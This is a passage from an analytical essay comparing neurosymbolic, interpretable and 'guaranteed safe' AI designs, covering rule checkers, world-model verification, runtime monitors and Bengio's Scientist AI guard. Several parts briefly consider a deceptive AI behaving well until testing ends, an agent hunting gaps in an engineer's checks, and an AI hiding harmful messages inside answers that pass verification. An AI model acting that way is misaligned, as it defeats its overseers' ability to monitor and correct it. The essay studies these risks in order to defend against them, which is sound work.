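| Zhang and colleagues: safe AI requires a combination of knowledge and data | Robustness; predictability | Absolute, but only about what is necessary | Separate failures of symbolic AI and deep learning |
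| Zhang and colleagues: a working dual-space machine would be explainable and robust | Robustness; predictability | Conditional on building it | Analogy with the brain; results on components |
| BIGAI: Zhu says explicit architecture leaves people better equipped for control | Predictability and correctability | Conditional and comparative | Reasoning alone |
| BIGAI: mutual theory of mind may bring in the golden rule | Goals | A possibility | Reasoning alone |
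| Caixin: the CUV approach enables explainable AI for medicine and law | Predictability | Absolute | Criticism of large models |
| Zeng and colleagues: preset needs make machines far safer than current AI | Goals | Comparative, in places absolute | Patents and analogies with children |
| Hu: people can trace every decision to auditable values | Predictability; goals | Absolute | Two small simulated scenarios |

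The more established authors attach more conditions to their claims, and the boldest claims have the least evidence. None of the claims in the table is about resistance to misuse, the fourth sense of safety. Hu comes closest, unintentionally, when he remarks that changing the initial weights can easily alter the system's "personality". Hu presents this as an advantage for people who want to align the system, and doesn't discuss who else might edit the weights.

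## Western arguments for neurosymbolic and inherently interpretable systems

Western writers argue for both neurosymbolic systems and inherently interpretable models, and the two arguments are easy to confuse. The argument for neurosymbolic systems is that if part of a machine's knowledge is in explicit rules, people can inspect, edit and enforce those rules, while a neural network handles images and sound. The argument for inherently interpretable models is that people can follow the calculation that produces a decision. A design can satisfy only one of these arguments. For example, AlphaProof's checker rejects every false proof, but the network's choices remain opaque. People can read all of IBM's two loan rules, but nothing in that model could stop a bad loan.

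### The network that could not copy an odd number

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for hybrids for about 30 years. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) gives the example of a network trained to return four-digit binary numbers unchanged. Every training example is even and therefore ends in 0. The network learns to copy new even numbers such as 1110, but when it receives 1111 it typically returns 1110. Its last output unit only ever had to produce a 0 in training, and it continues to do so. Marcus found that adding layers and units made no difference.

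A programmer would write f(x) = x, where x is a variable that can take any value, so the function works the same way on numbers it has never been given. Marcus bases his case for symbols on this property. A rule over variables covers a whole class of cases, while a network of this kind generalises well only near its training examples. If the machine really follows the rule, it is more predictable as well as more robust, because a supervisor who knows the rule can predict the machine's output for a new input.

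Rules over variables don't explain how a machine learns, so Marcus wants to combine them with learning. He would then add a large store of knowledge (including causal knowledge), methods for reasoning over it, and what he calls cognitive models, running records of the people and objects in a situation. His example of a system with only some of these parts is Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common sense in a form machines can use. Cyc can represent rich models of a situation, but it can't derive them from pictures or ordinary text.

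His safety claim is limited. He calls hybrids necessary for robust intelligence "but not sufficient", and treats reliability as one of many conditions for trust, alongside values and good engineering practice. He argues that hybrids would make systems more robust and somewhat easier to debug, but leaves open what the machine's goals should be.

Marcus took several examples from GPT-2, a 2019 language model that gave the number of frogs on a log as seventeen instead of seven. Such mistakes are weak evidence about the models of 2026. He also responded to Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" holds that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Marcus argued that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, were closed problems, while common sense is open-ended. That argument was stronger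 in 2020, before language models took on open-ended writing and programming.

Marcus cites newer evidence in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. In a 2026 robotics study from Tufts University, models attempted the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces in a fixed order. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time, against 34% for the best end-to-end model. It also solved a four-block version 78% of the time, while the end-to-end models failed entirely. Marcus notes that the researchers built this hybrid specifically for the task, and he calls the neurosymbolic approach "not a panacea". An all-purpose hybrid is much harder to build. William Regli of the University of Maryland, in Scientific American, compares the job to designing a "two-headed beast".

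Marcus's most relevant point about control, which he made to Communications of the ACM, is that people can't tell a language model not to lie and rely on it to comply. An instruction in a prompt is one more input to the network, which may or may not act on it. A rule in a separate program can block an action whatever the network computes, provided the action has to pass through that program.

### Editing a torque limit

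*Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026), a position paper from Bosch's AI centre in Pittsburgh, describes a robot that fastens small screws into an aluminium part. The example illustrates what it means to inspect, edit and enforce a rule. A vision model estimates that a screw's thread is size M3, with a confidence of 0.70. The factory's design files give the size of the hole, also M3, and the alloy. A symbolic planner looks up the size and alloy in a table, finds a maximum torque of 0.6 newton metres, and writes a plan to pick up, align, insert and tighten the screw, then check the torque. The planner checks every step against the rules before the controller receives it. During tightening, the robot stops if resistance rises too steeply, which suggests that the screw has gone in crooked.

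The neurosymbolic argument is most persuasive here, because an auditor can read the 0.6 in the table. If screws keep going in crooked, an engineer can approve a change to 0.55 in one place, without retraining the network. In an end-to-end robot, the same limit would be spread across millions of weights, and changing it would require retraining and new tests.

Some rules depend on the network more than others. The torque limit comes from the design files, so a camera error can't alter it. Another rule allows tightening only if the threads of the screw and the hole match, and to check this the planner has to use the camera's estimate. If the vision model mistakes an M2.5 screw for an M3, the check passes and the robot tightens the wrong screw without breaking any rule. Wickramarachchi and colleagues acknowledge that the planner can check plans only relative to its abstract model and stated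 assumptions. They attach a confidence figure to each camera-based fact so that the planner can hold back when the figure is low. This helps if the figure is reliable, but the Inception network that labelled the Alps a dog was 99.99% confident.

Unlike factories, most places have no design files. No file lists where people are standing in a kitchen, so a household robot's rule about keeping its distance from them depends entirely on perception. The more a rule concerns people, the less the symbolic part can ensure by itself. The Bosch proposal also includes no experiment.

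### Which part has the last word

"Neurosymbolic" covers designs that divide the work in very different ways. Chiatti and colleagues, in their RAIL principles, place systems on four scales:

- Reasoning runs from implicit pattern-matching to formal logic.
- Assurances run from none, through constraints that training encourages, to requirements that the architecture guarantees.
- Interfacing concerns how well people and the system can pass knowledge to each other.
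- Learning runs from fixed knowledge with no learning, through learning from data alone and learning that existing knowledge guides, to systems that revise their own knowledge as they learn.

The scales are useful for comparing designs, although the researchers describe them only qualitatively and give no metrics. None of the four directly shows which component decides when the network and the rules disagree, which is the first thing anyone who wants to control the system needs to know.

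In one arrangement, a network proposes outputs and a solver or rules engine checks them. AlphaProof works this way, and *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to engineering and space operations. In the *GURU* system, learned models suggest actions, a rules engine compares each consequential action with hard limits, and a physics solver validated by engineers makes the final decision. The rules engine can veto an action regardless of its expected benefit. The Chinese proposals of Zeng and Hu instead add up benefits and harms, so a large enough benefit can justify almost anything. Grosvenor and colleagues hold that controllability has to mean "a check that can refuse an action", which asking a model to be careful doesn't provide.

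They work for the company that makes GURU, and their headline numbers measure usefulness. The share of airflow simulations that ran to a stable answer on unfamiliar aircraft shapes rose from under 1% to 74% over 100 attempts. That doesn't show how often the rules engine stopped something dangerous or failed to. Several parts of their most demanding application, the control of small nuclear reactors, are still research targets.

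A veto has two further limits. First, refusing an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. That holds when a checker rejects a proof, but not when an aircraft is in flight. Control engineers have long dealt with this by keeping a simpler, verified controller in reserve, a pattern known as Simplex, which GURU extends. Second, a checker enforces only what someone has written down. Lean has an exact definition of a valid proof, but nobody has an exact definition of a fair loan or a well-treated patient. Guaranteed-safe proposals, which ask for proofs about an AI system's effects, face the same difficulty.

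Checking a proposal also doesn't reveal why the system made it. Chiatti and colleagues describe an asymmetry in DeepMind's systems, where people can easily add new rules or lemmas but get little explanation from the system. An operator can forbid an action without finding out why the system keeps attempting it. If the attempts come from a bad goal, the system may eventually find a harmful action that no rule covers.

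Other designs use logic during training. Engineers turn a rule into a formula that scores how well the network's outputs satisfy it, then add a penalty for any shortfall. Take the rule "if there is a child ahead, brake", and suppose a driving network gives "child ahead" a score of 0.9 and "brake" a score of 0.6. One common version of fuzzy logic scores the rule at 1 − 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.7, which leaves a penalty of 0.3. Training can remove the penalty by raising the braking score to 0.9. It can also do so by lowering the child score to 0.6, which would be dangerous, and only the labels on the training images counteract that. The rule is no longer used once training ends, so this method influences the network's behavior but gives people no way to block a particular action.

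A stricter variant adds a final layer that gives forbidden outputs a probability of zero. If the network gives accelerating a probability of 0.8 and braking 0.2, and the layer rules out accelerating, the probability of braking rises to 1. The output can't break the rule given what the network has recognised, but if the network doesn't recognise the child, the layer won't rule out accelerating.

The arrangement most people now encounter is a language model that calls tools. A tool may return an exact answer, but the model determines whether to call the tool, what input to send, and how to use the result. Chiatti and colleagues warn that an early mistake in choosing a tool can spread through later steps. The model remains in control unless a separate program can block its tool calls. Many companies already write such programs, usually as improvised code around the model.

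This affects how much Marcus can claim from recent products. According to the host's summary of Antithesis' 2026 interview *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus thinks AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for example in the programming agent Claude Code. Marcus (2026) called this trend "absolute vindication" in a post on X in May. The trend supports his claim that symbols make systems more capable, but it lends much less support to the claim about control, because a model that calls tools can still make the final decision. Marcus himself writes that Claude Code is impressive but still can't be trusted.

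Chattopadhyay, Dandekar and Roy (2025) go further in *Learning and Reasoning with Model-Grounded Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Systems* and call the language model itself symbolic. They treat ordinary language as the symbols and the model's internal space as what gives them meaning. In their example, an agent in a text adventure has a rule that it must not harm innocents, and if it tries to, a second language model reminds it of the rule. People can read and edit the rule, but one learned model interprets it and another decides whether to heed the reminder. In their experiments with maths problems, the whole method became unreliable if the judging model was weak.

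| Arrangement | Final authority | What people can control |
|---|---|---|
| Network proposes, checker disposes (AlphaProof, GURU) | The checker, and whoever writes its rules | Which actions go ahead, as far as the rules and sensors can describe them |
| Logic as a penalty in training | The network | Its general tendencies |
| Final layer that removes forbidden outputs | The layer, acting on what the network recognised | The limits on each output |
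| Language model calls tools | The language model, unless a separate program can refuse the call | Which tools exist and what they permit |
| Language model reminds language model | Learned models throughout | The wording of the rules |

The case for safety through explicit rules is strongest for designs in which a component outside the neural network can reject its output, but even for these designs the case is incomplete. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, lists among its open research problems how to use symbolic reasoning to strengthen assurances about neural networks.

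### Getting the rules back out of a network

Artur d'Avila Garcez, one of the RAIL co-authors, hopes for more than an external checker. He and Luis Lamb called neurosymbolic AI "the 3rd wave" in the title of a 2023 paper, a phrase close to Zhang Bo's "third generation". d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, describes a cycle in which engineers translate rules into a network, train it on data, extract new rules from it, reason about them, and put the corrected rules back. He offers this "alignment via knowledge sharing" as an alternative to aligning models by reinforcement learning.

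Suppose a rule extracted from a diagnostic network has the form A → B, meaning that whenever one group of units is active, so is another. A doctor can then ask what would have to change in A for the probability of B to fall below one half, and whether B ever occurs without A. If an answer is medically absurd, she has found a fault and can say what it is. Someone who sees only the final diagnosis would find it much harder to identify the fault.

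D'Avila Garcez calls extraction the main bottleneck and thinks that extracting knowledge from a network as large as a language model may be impossible. He would instead extract rules from small parts of a network during training. Extracted rules also don't always match the network, and the share of cases in which the two disagree is called the "fidelity error".

That error limits one of his stronger claims, that discrete rules stop mistakes from accumulating over a long chain of reasoning, as they can in a network's numerical calculations. This is true within the logic. But if each of ten extracted rules matches the network in 95% of cases, and the mismatches are independent, all ten match in only about 60% of cases. A valid derivation from those rules may therefore still be wrong about what the network will do.

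If rules extracted from a neural network replace it, people can judge them as a model in their own right, and how closely they match the network no longer matters. If the network still makes the decisions, the rules are a post hoc explanation of it, and Cynthia Rudin's objection to such explanations applies.

### Why a faithful explanation would replace the model

Rudin argues against post hoc explanations partly because a perfect one would make the original model redundant. She also shows how imperfect explanations can mislead people.

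Rudin argues that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know which cases it gets wrong. Even perfect agreement would not be enough, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that never used race could produce the same pattern.

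An explanation can also be accurate but give almost no information. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that affected a network's output. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show the user which parts of the image affected the output, but not how the network used them.

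Rudin's argument rules out an explanation that is short, complete and faithful for any model that has no short description. It doesn't show that all explanations must be wrong, because an explanation can be partial and true. For example, "This applicant's age made no difference" could be exactly right for an opaque model, and someone could test it by changing the age and running the model again. Rudin also concedes that explanations can help find faults. She discusses a network that read chest X-rays partly by the word "portable" on the image, which reveals the type of machine rather than the state of the lungs, and says that even a post hoc explanation would have exposed this. *Science of Safe AI* would class such a model as unsafe even when its diagnoses are correct, because it reaches them for the wrong reasons.

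### Many good models, and perhaps a simple one

These arguments matter in practice only if interpretable models also work well. Rudin's first example is a set of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS derived from records in Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. She reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items of information.

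If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three. Anyone can also see that the first rule treats men and women differently, and can object to it. COMPAS might be readable too. Rudin notes that experts designed it without machine learning and that its documentation suggests an interpretable model. But it is a trade secret, and a readable architecture helps the public only if the owner discloses the model.

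Rudin's general reason for expecting simple models to exist is the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For a given set of data, it contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

R(ε) = { f : error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε }

Here ε is the loss of accuracy that people will accept. On the FICO loan data, the best model reached about 74% accuracy and IBM's two rules reached 72%, so the two rules belong to the set if ε is two percentage points but not if it is one.

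Rudin then argues that, because data are finite, many different models may fit them almost equally well. She suspects that this is common, because very different algorithms often score alike on the same data. If the set of well-fitting models is large and varied, it probably includes some that simpler models can approximate closely, and those simpler models then belong to the set too. She rightly hedges each step, with "probably", "often" and "if this theory holds", because the argument is about what to expect, and a particular problem could have no simple solution.

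Finding the simple model is a separate problem. CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises the error rate plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Such problems are computationally hard in general, although CORELS solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

Marcus's copying task shows why the choice within the set matters. "Copy all four digits" and "copy three digits and write a 0" both fit every even number perfectly, so both belong to the set even when ε is zero, and more even-numbered data can't separate them. Someone who reads the two rules and knows the purpose of the task can tell them apart in seconds, while someone with an opaque network may not notice a problem until an odd number appears. Readability lets people apply knowledge that is missing from the data, so it helps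 little when they lack that knowledge too, for instance when nobody knows whether a pattern from Florida holds in Ohio.

### What "interpretable" means, and who decides

Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, objected in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that researchers use "interpretability" for several different properties. A person might be able to work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, each part of the model might make sense separately, or the training method might be understood well enough that people know what it will converge to. A model can have one of these properties and lack another, so Lipton doubted the claim that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks. For example, a linear model with thousands of heavily processed inputs may be too complicated for anyone to follow.

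The loan rules support his point. A clerk can work through them in a minute, but one of their inputs is an outside credit score. The clerk knows that the applicant needs 76 and has 74, but not how the 74 was calculated, so part of the opacity has moved from the model to its inputs.

Rudin's answer is to ask people in each field to define interpretability for themselves, since she doesn't believe in a single definition either. She observes that researchers use many measures of accuracy and don't demand one that suits every purpose. Counting conditions makes no sense for pictures, so for these she asks how people explain their judgements to each other. Bird-watchers, for example, point to the throat or the feathers. Her colleagues therefore built a network that identifies a bird, such as a clay-coloured sparrow, by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs and adding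 up the similarities. The explanation isn't post hoc, because the network calculates its answer from these comparisons. But the network also learns what counts as similar, so a user who sees it match two throats can't tell whether it did so because of colour, texture or lighting.

This answers Lipton within a field where experts can agree on what they need to see. It doesn't support the unqualified claim that interpretable AI is safer, because that claim doesn't specify which property is meant or who must be able to use it.

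### From bail to general AI

Rudin writes about high-stakes decisions such as bail, credit and medical diagnosis. She proposes that for some of them the law should forbid an opaque model where an equally accurate readable one exists, or at least make companies report how well readable models perform. She says she has not yet met a high-stakes application that needs a fully opaque model, which is a report of her experience in such fields. She makes no claim about artificial general intelligence. Anyone who extends her argument that far needs several more premises:

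- A readable model of general intelligence exists and performs about as well as the opaque ones. The Rashomon argument makes this plausible for tables with a few dozen meaningful columns. For a system that writes software and runs a household, nobody knows whether the set of good models contains anything that a person could read.
- People can find that model. CORELS searches for short lists of rules about a few facts, and the search becomes much harder as the number of possible conditions grows.
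- There is an agreed sense of "readable" for a system without a fixed field. Rudin's answer to Lipton relies on experts in each domain, and a general system works in all of them, including some that have no experts yet.
- Someone reads the model in time. A judge considers one defendant at a time and can overrule the score. An agent may take thousands of steps before anyone looks.
- Understanding a prediction carries over to controlling an agent. The bail model returns a label and then stops. An agent acts, changes its surroundings and has to respond to the results, so a person may understand each step and still fail to foresee where the steps lead.
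- Faults in the model are the main danger. Rudin's examples are mistakes, secrecy and bad data. An agent with harmful goals, or an owner with harmful plans, is a different problem, and readability would only help people to notice it.

These premises are currently assumptions, and evidence from bail or credit decisions can't establish them. None is absurd, though, and progress on the first two would matter a lot.

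The argument for a neurosymbolic design with an independent checker rests on fewer of these premises, because the checker can restrain a planner that nobody understands. It also assumes that people can state what the system must never do in terms the checker can evaluate. A torque limit can be stated this way in one line of a table, but nobody has managed to state "do not harm anyone" in such terms.

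## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs relative to a world model

A checker can enforce a torque limit by comparing two numbers, but to refuse every harmful action it would have to work out what each action leads to, which takes a model of the world. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals that add such a model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. Its seventeen authors include Bengio, Russell and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. The paper came about partly because several of them found out at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit how similar their plans were.

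Proponents of guaranteed safe AI start from the claim that testing can't give high confidence in a powerful system. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a mistake probably has a low failure rate, but only while driving conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. A deceptive system could also recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Proponents compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a capable AI agent, unlike steel, might search for gaps in an engineer's calculations.

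### An opaque machine behind a readable gate

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry meals along its corridors. A guaranteed-safe design would have three parts besides the robot's own AI:

- The world model describes what can happen after each command, including how the robot brakes and how people near it may move.
- The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. Here it might limit the chance of a collision that injures someone.
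- The verifier works out whether the robot's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that outsiders can check.

Without the world model, a verifier could check rules about the robot's outputs, such as a top speed, but not whether anyone gets hurt.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow the robot's own AI to be built in any way, even as an opaque neural network, as long as the verifier can establish that it, or each of its outputs, meets the specification. People need to be able to audit the world model, the specification and the proof, but not the AI itself. This is the main difference from Rudin, who wants a readable decision-maker, and from Zhu Songchun, who wants readable values inside the agent.

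The argument for making the world model readable instead of the agent is that the world may be simpler than a good policy for acting in it. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can write a program as skilled as a grandmaster in a form that people can follow. Dalrymple and colleagues call it an empirical question whether the world or the policy is easier to make readable in a given field. The policy could easily be the simpler of the two in the hospital, where "stop whenever anyone comes near" is much easier to write down than a model of how visitors behave.

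The design also lets people predict the limits of the robot's behaviour, though not what it does within them. People can correct those limits by editing the specification. They can also debate them in public, which the paper counts as a benefit for democratic oversight. The agent can have any goals, since the gate only has to stop them from causing harm. The design protects against misuse only if the people who write the specification have good intentions.

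### What the certificate guarantees

In its simplest form the guarantee is a bound on a conditional probability:

P(harm | π, m) ≤ δ

Here π is the policy, the rule by which the AI chooses an action from everything it has observed and done so far. The world model is m, and δ is the highest risk that people will accept, which the authors think society should ideally settle by deliberation. In the formal definition, m can give a set of probability distributions over the possible results of an action, rather than a single probability for each result, and the verifier then has to establish the bound for every distribution in the set.

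Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is among the most substantial critiques of the programme. Defenders answered it and other critiques in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, though not on behalf of all seventeen signatories of the 2024 paper. Dickson would accept formal models as a source of rough failure rates, but he objects that advocates mostly promise proofs that "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%". The defenders reply that there are several kinds of guarantee between these two. For example, a proof can establish that two subsystems never run at the same time, that the chance of overheating is at most 1%, or that an estimate of that chance will approach a correct bound as the computer runs for longer.

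The reply is right that the 2024 paper's definition allows all of these. But the last kind, a proof that an estimate would eventually be right, gives much less than the word "guaranteed" suggests. Even the defenders say that nobody can fully trust such an estimate at any given moment, because the computation may not yet have reached an important case. The proof is therefore of little use to a hospital manager who has to decide today.

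### Grades of model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table condenses their three scales.

| Component | Lower grades | Middle grades | Upper grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, 0 to 5 | No model (0); an opaque learned simulator (1) | Learned causal models that people test against human-made ones (2); causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics (4); a proof that holds in every possible world, so that no model is necessary (5) |
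| Specification, 0 to 7 | None (0); a panel of human judges (1); ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets (2) | Hand-written rules for a few properties (3); logic whose terms neural networks connect to the world (4); AI-written parts that people audit (5) | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety (6); everything that people might want in every context (7) |
| Verifier, 0 to 10 | No quantitative guarantee (0); ad hoc or standard tests (1–2) | Automated searches for failures (3–5); searches that would cover every input if they ran forever (6–7) | A known limit on what the search has missed (8); a sound bound on the probability of failure (9); the same with a proof that people can read (10) |

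"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But a high grade for one of the three parts doesn't make up for a low grade for another. A level-9 proof can be mathematically flawless and still be about a level-1 simulator that nobody understands. The paper therefore says that world models should ideally be ones people can interpret.

Level 4 of the specification scale brings back the symbol grounding problem. As with the household robot's rule about keeping its distance, a proof about "people" covers only those the neural network recognises, so it may not cover a patient lying under a blanket. A system-level specification avoids part of this problem because engineers can require that a car never hits anything without formally defining correct object recognition. The proof still needs an assumption about how often the car's sensors miss something.

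General harm is harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until a capable system optimises for it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes specifying only the states that the system must not enter, separately from its task, and leaving out the rest of human preferences. That works for temperatures and collisions, but other kinds of harm remain hard to specify, including for Chinese designs with explicit values.

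AI has helped most with the verifier. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a few hundred lines of simple code can check it, so people can trust the result without understanding the proof or the machine that found it. Dickson grants that AI will help with proving, but says that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. The defenders expect AI assistants to help there too, by drafting models and looking for counterexamples. They want human experts to audit the result, because a fully automated process could build an AI's mistakes or hidden aims into the model. Progress since then has made Dickson's point more pressing, because as proofs become easier to produce, a larger share of the remaining risk lies in the assumptions.

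### How a sound proof can understate the risk elevenfold

The hospital robot shows how much the assumptions can matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a verifier certifies a risk of injury of at most one in a million per hour. The proof is correct, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out a real way for things to go wrong, such as skidding on a freshly mopped floor. If the model does leave it out, skidding injures someone at a rate of one in a thousand per hour. The total risk is then about:

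0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011

That is 1.1 in 100,000 per hour, eleven times the certified figure. Tightening the verifier's bound to one in a billion would still leave the total at about one in 100,000, while halving the chance of an omission to 0.5% would cut it to six in a million. In this example, talking to the cleaning staff to find omissions might improve safety more than strengthening the proof, and take less time.

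Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong, and want its builders to include that uncertainty. If the hospital's engineers did so, the verifier would report 1.1 in 100,000 instead of certifying one in a million. That certificate would better reflect the uncertainty, but no proof can supply the 1%, because it is a judgement about what the engineers have failed to think of. The calculation is simple only because the example assumes that someone knows this number.

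The paper also gives a simple bound for errors that build up over time. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so even if ε is one in a million, the bound for that hour is only about 96.5%. This is pessimistic, because it treats every modelling error as a violation, and most errors would injure nobody. Still, it explains why Dickson expects guarantees to cover short periods at best.

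Defenders have two practical answers from conventional engineering. One is a runtime monitor, which compares sensor readings with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious controller when they diverge. If a monitor caught nine in ten of the skids before anyone got hurt, the hospital's total risk would fall to two in a million per hour.

The other answer is black-box simplex, a relative of the Simplex pattern in GURU that lets the advanced controller be opaque. At each step, the verifier checks whether the simple backup could still bring the system to safety if the advanced controller kept going for two more steps. If it could not, the backup takes over. For a drone, this means repeatedly checking that it could still land, which is much easier than proving that a whole flight will be safe. A series of short guarantees can therefore protect a long operation. This answers Dickson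 for machines with a reliable way back to safety, but a backup controller cannot undo some actions, such as publishing instructions for making a toxin.

### Whether a readable model can predict well enough

A world model has to be readable enough to audit and accurate enough to trust, and these aims may conflict. Many systems act among people, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. Such a model would amount to a general AI.

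Their solution is to predict less. Suppose the robot's model doesn't predict where a visitor will walk, only that she can move at up to two metres per second in any direction. If the robot needs half a second and 0.3 metres to stop, it has to start braking while she is at least 1.3 metres away. The model is correct about everything it covers, even though it leaves out her intentions. Specialists call this a sound overapproximation, because the model includes everything that can happen, as well as many things that never will.

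The guarantee makes the robot less useful. In a corridor two metres wide with people on both sides, it would hardly ever move. The hospital could let it come closer to people by assuming that they walk more slowly, but then the guarantee wouldn't hold around a running child. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* includes a biological example with the same trade-off. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, the defenders would check each of its proteins against the proteins on the surface of human cells and reject anything that could help it enter. They acknowledge that this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

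The defenders' example of a simple model that predicts well is the simulation in which a Google DeepMind robot learned to play table tennis. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to simulate, but three extra virtual springs were accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. This is decent evidence that a rough model can support skilled behaviour, but weaker evidence about safety, because a rare error in the springs only loses the robot a point, and the defenders admit that the model has no certified bound on its error.

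Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that the most worrying AI systems would carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. I think this proves less than they need. The accurate model might exist only in the AI's weights, where nobody can audit it. An attacker also needs to understand much less than a defender does, because one weakness is enough for an attack.

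Proponents of guaranteed safe AI add that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world, and that theirs at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is true and important, but people tend to trust a number more than a report that testing found no problems, and that extra trust has to be justified.

In their reply, the defenders narrow the claim considerably. The 2024 paper presented guaranteed safe AI as "a family of engineering strategies for solving this problem in general", with examples including household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate. The defenders now recommend it for fields with solid science and no dominant chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains. They exclude chatbots, problems that depend on what individual people do, giving an advanced AI good goals, and AI capable of discovering and exploiting new physics. They hope to regain some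 breadth by using the same tools to build many narrow applications.

This version is much easier to defend, but it leaves out most of what Zhu means by general AI, since his example of an agent that interrupts its cleaning to comfort a baby depends entirely on individual people. In the fields that remain, the approach has an advantage over Zhu's gradual loosening of permissions, because a proof can cover situations the agent has not yet met, provided the model includes them.

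The defenders also address the worry that an AI could hide a harmful message inside a solution that passes every check. They would ask for a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Where there is no such proof, they would accept a limit on the number of bits. For example, an AI choosing among 10,000 equally acceptable delivery schedules could convey about 13 bits. The method would be hard to apply to most useful tasks, such as writing a program, because they have a vast number of acceptable answers.

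### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger thesis

Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro took a stricter position in 2023, calling provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" in the title of their paper. Dalrymple and colleagues say this proposal would extend the proofs down to physics. Attackers have defeated formally verified software by exploiting physical properties of the hardware it runs on. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each proven to meet its specification and reveal tampering. They would then combine these into larger systems whose proofs build on those of their parts.

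They would also replace neural networks with conventional software where possible. AI tools would write the software directly, or extract the algorithm that a network has learned and turn it into code that a verifier can check. The decision-maker itself would then no longer be opaque, which brings this version closer to the approaches of Rudin and d'Avila Garcez. It also shares d'Avila Garcez's difficulty with extracting rules from very large networks.

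Dickson's best example against such claims is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers verified its software, but the guarantee covered only how the program would run, not the physical landing or a short circuit in the computer. He also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof, down to every transistor. The defenders propose cryptographic checks that tie a certificate to a particular device, and hardware that resists tampering. They concede that people would still have to trust the hardware. Inspecting the factory can reduce that problem in a way that a longer proof can't.

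Some of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples are modest and look achievable, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or AI chips that work only in a permitted place and for a limited time. These would be worth having even if the wider thesis is wrong. The 2024 paper, which they both signed, gives little support to their claim of an "only path". It says that guaranteed safe AI may not be the only way to obtain quantitative guarantees, and recommends a portfolio that includes testing and interpretability.

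### Scientist AI as a guard

Bengio's variant, Scientist AI, replaces much of the hand-built machinery with a learned predictor that would have no goals and take no actions. *Introducing LawZero* describes a system that would keep no memory between queries and would estimate the probability of a statement given other statements. It would treat what people write as observations of their behaviour, not as truths, much as a psychologist can study a sociopath without becoming one. If placed in front of an AI agent, it would estimate how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and reject those that are too risky.

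Like the Bayesian systems that Zhang Bo's group favours, the predictor is supposed to weigh many theories of the world. For a proposed action a and data D, the estimate has this form:

P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(harm | a, T) × P(T | D)

The sum runs over the theories T. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent running a laboratory wants to mix two chemicals. Under a theory with 95% probability, the chance of harm is one in 10,000, and under a rival theory with 5% probability, it is one in five. The weighted total is about 1%. A guard with a limit of one in a thousand would block the action, although it would allow it if it used only the leading theory. Summing over theories improves on using a single world model that leaves out the mopped floor. It fails if none of the theories includes the danger, and the sum is again only approximate.

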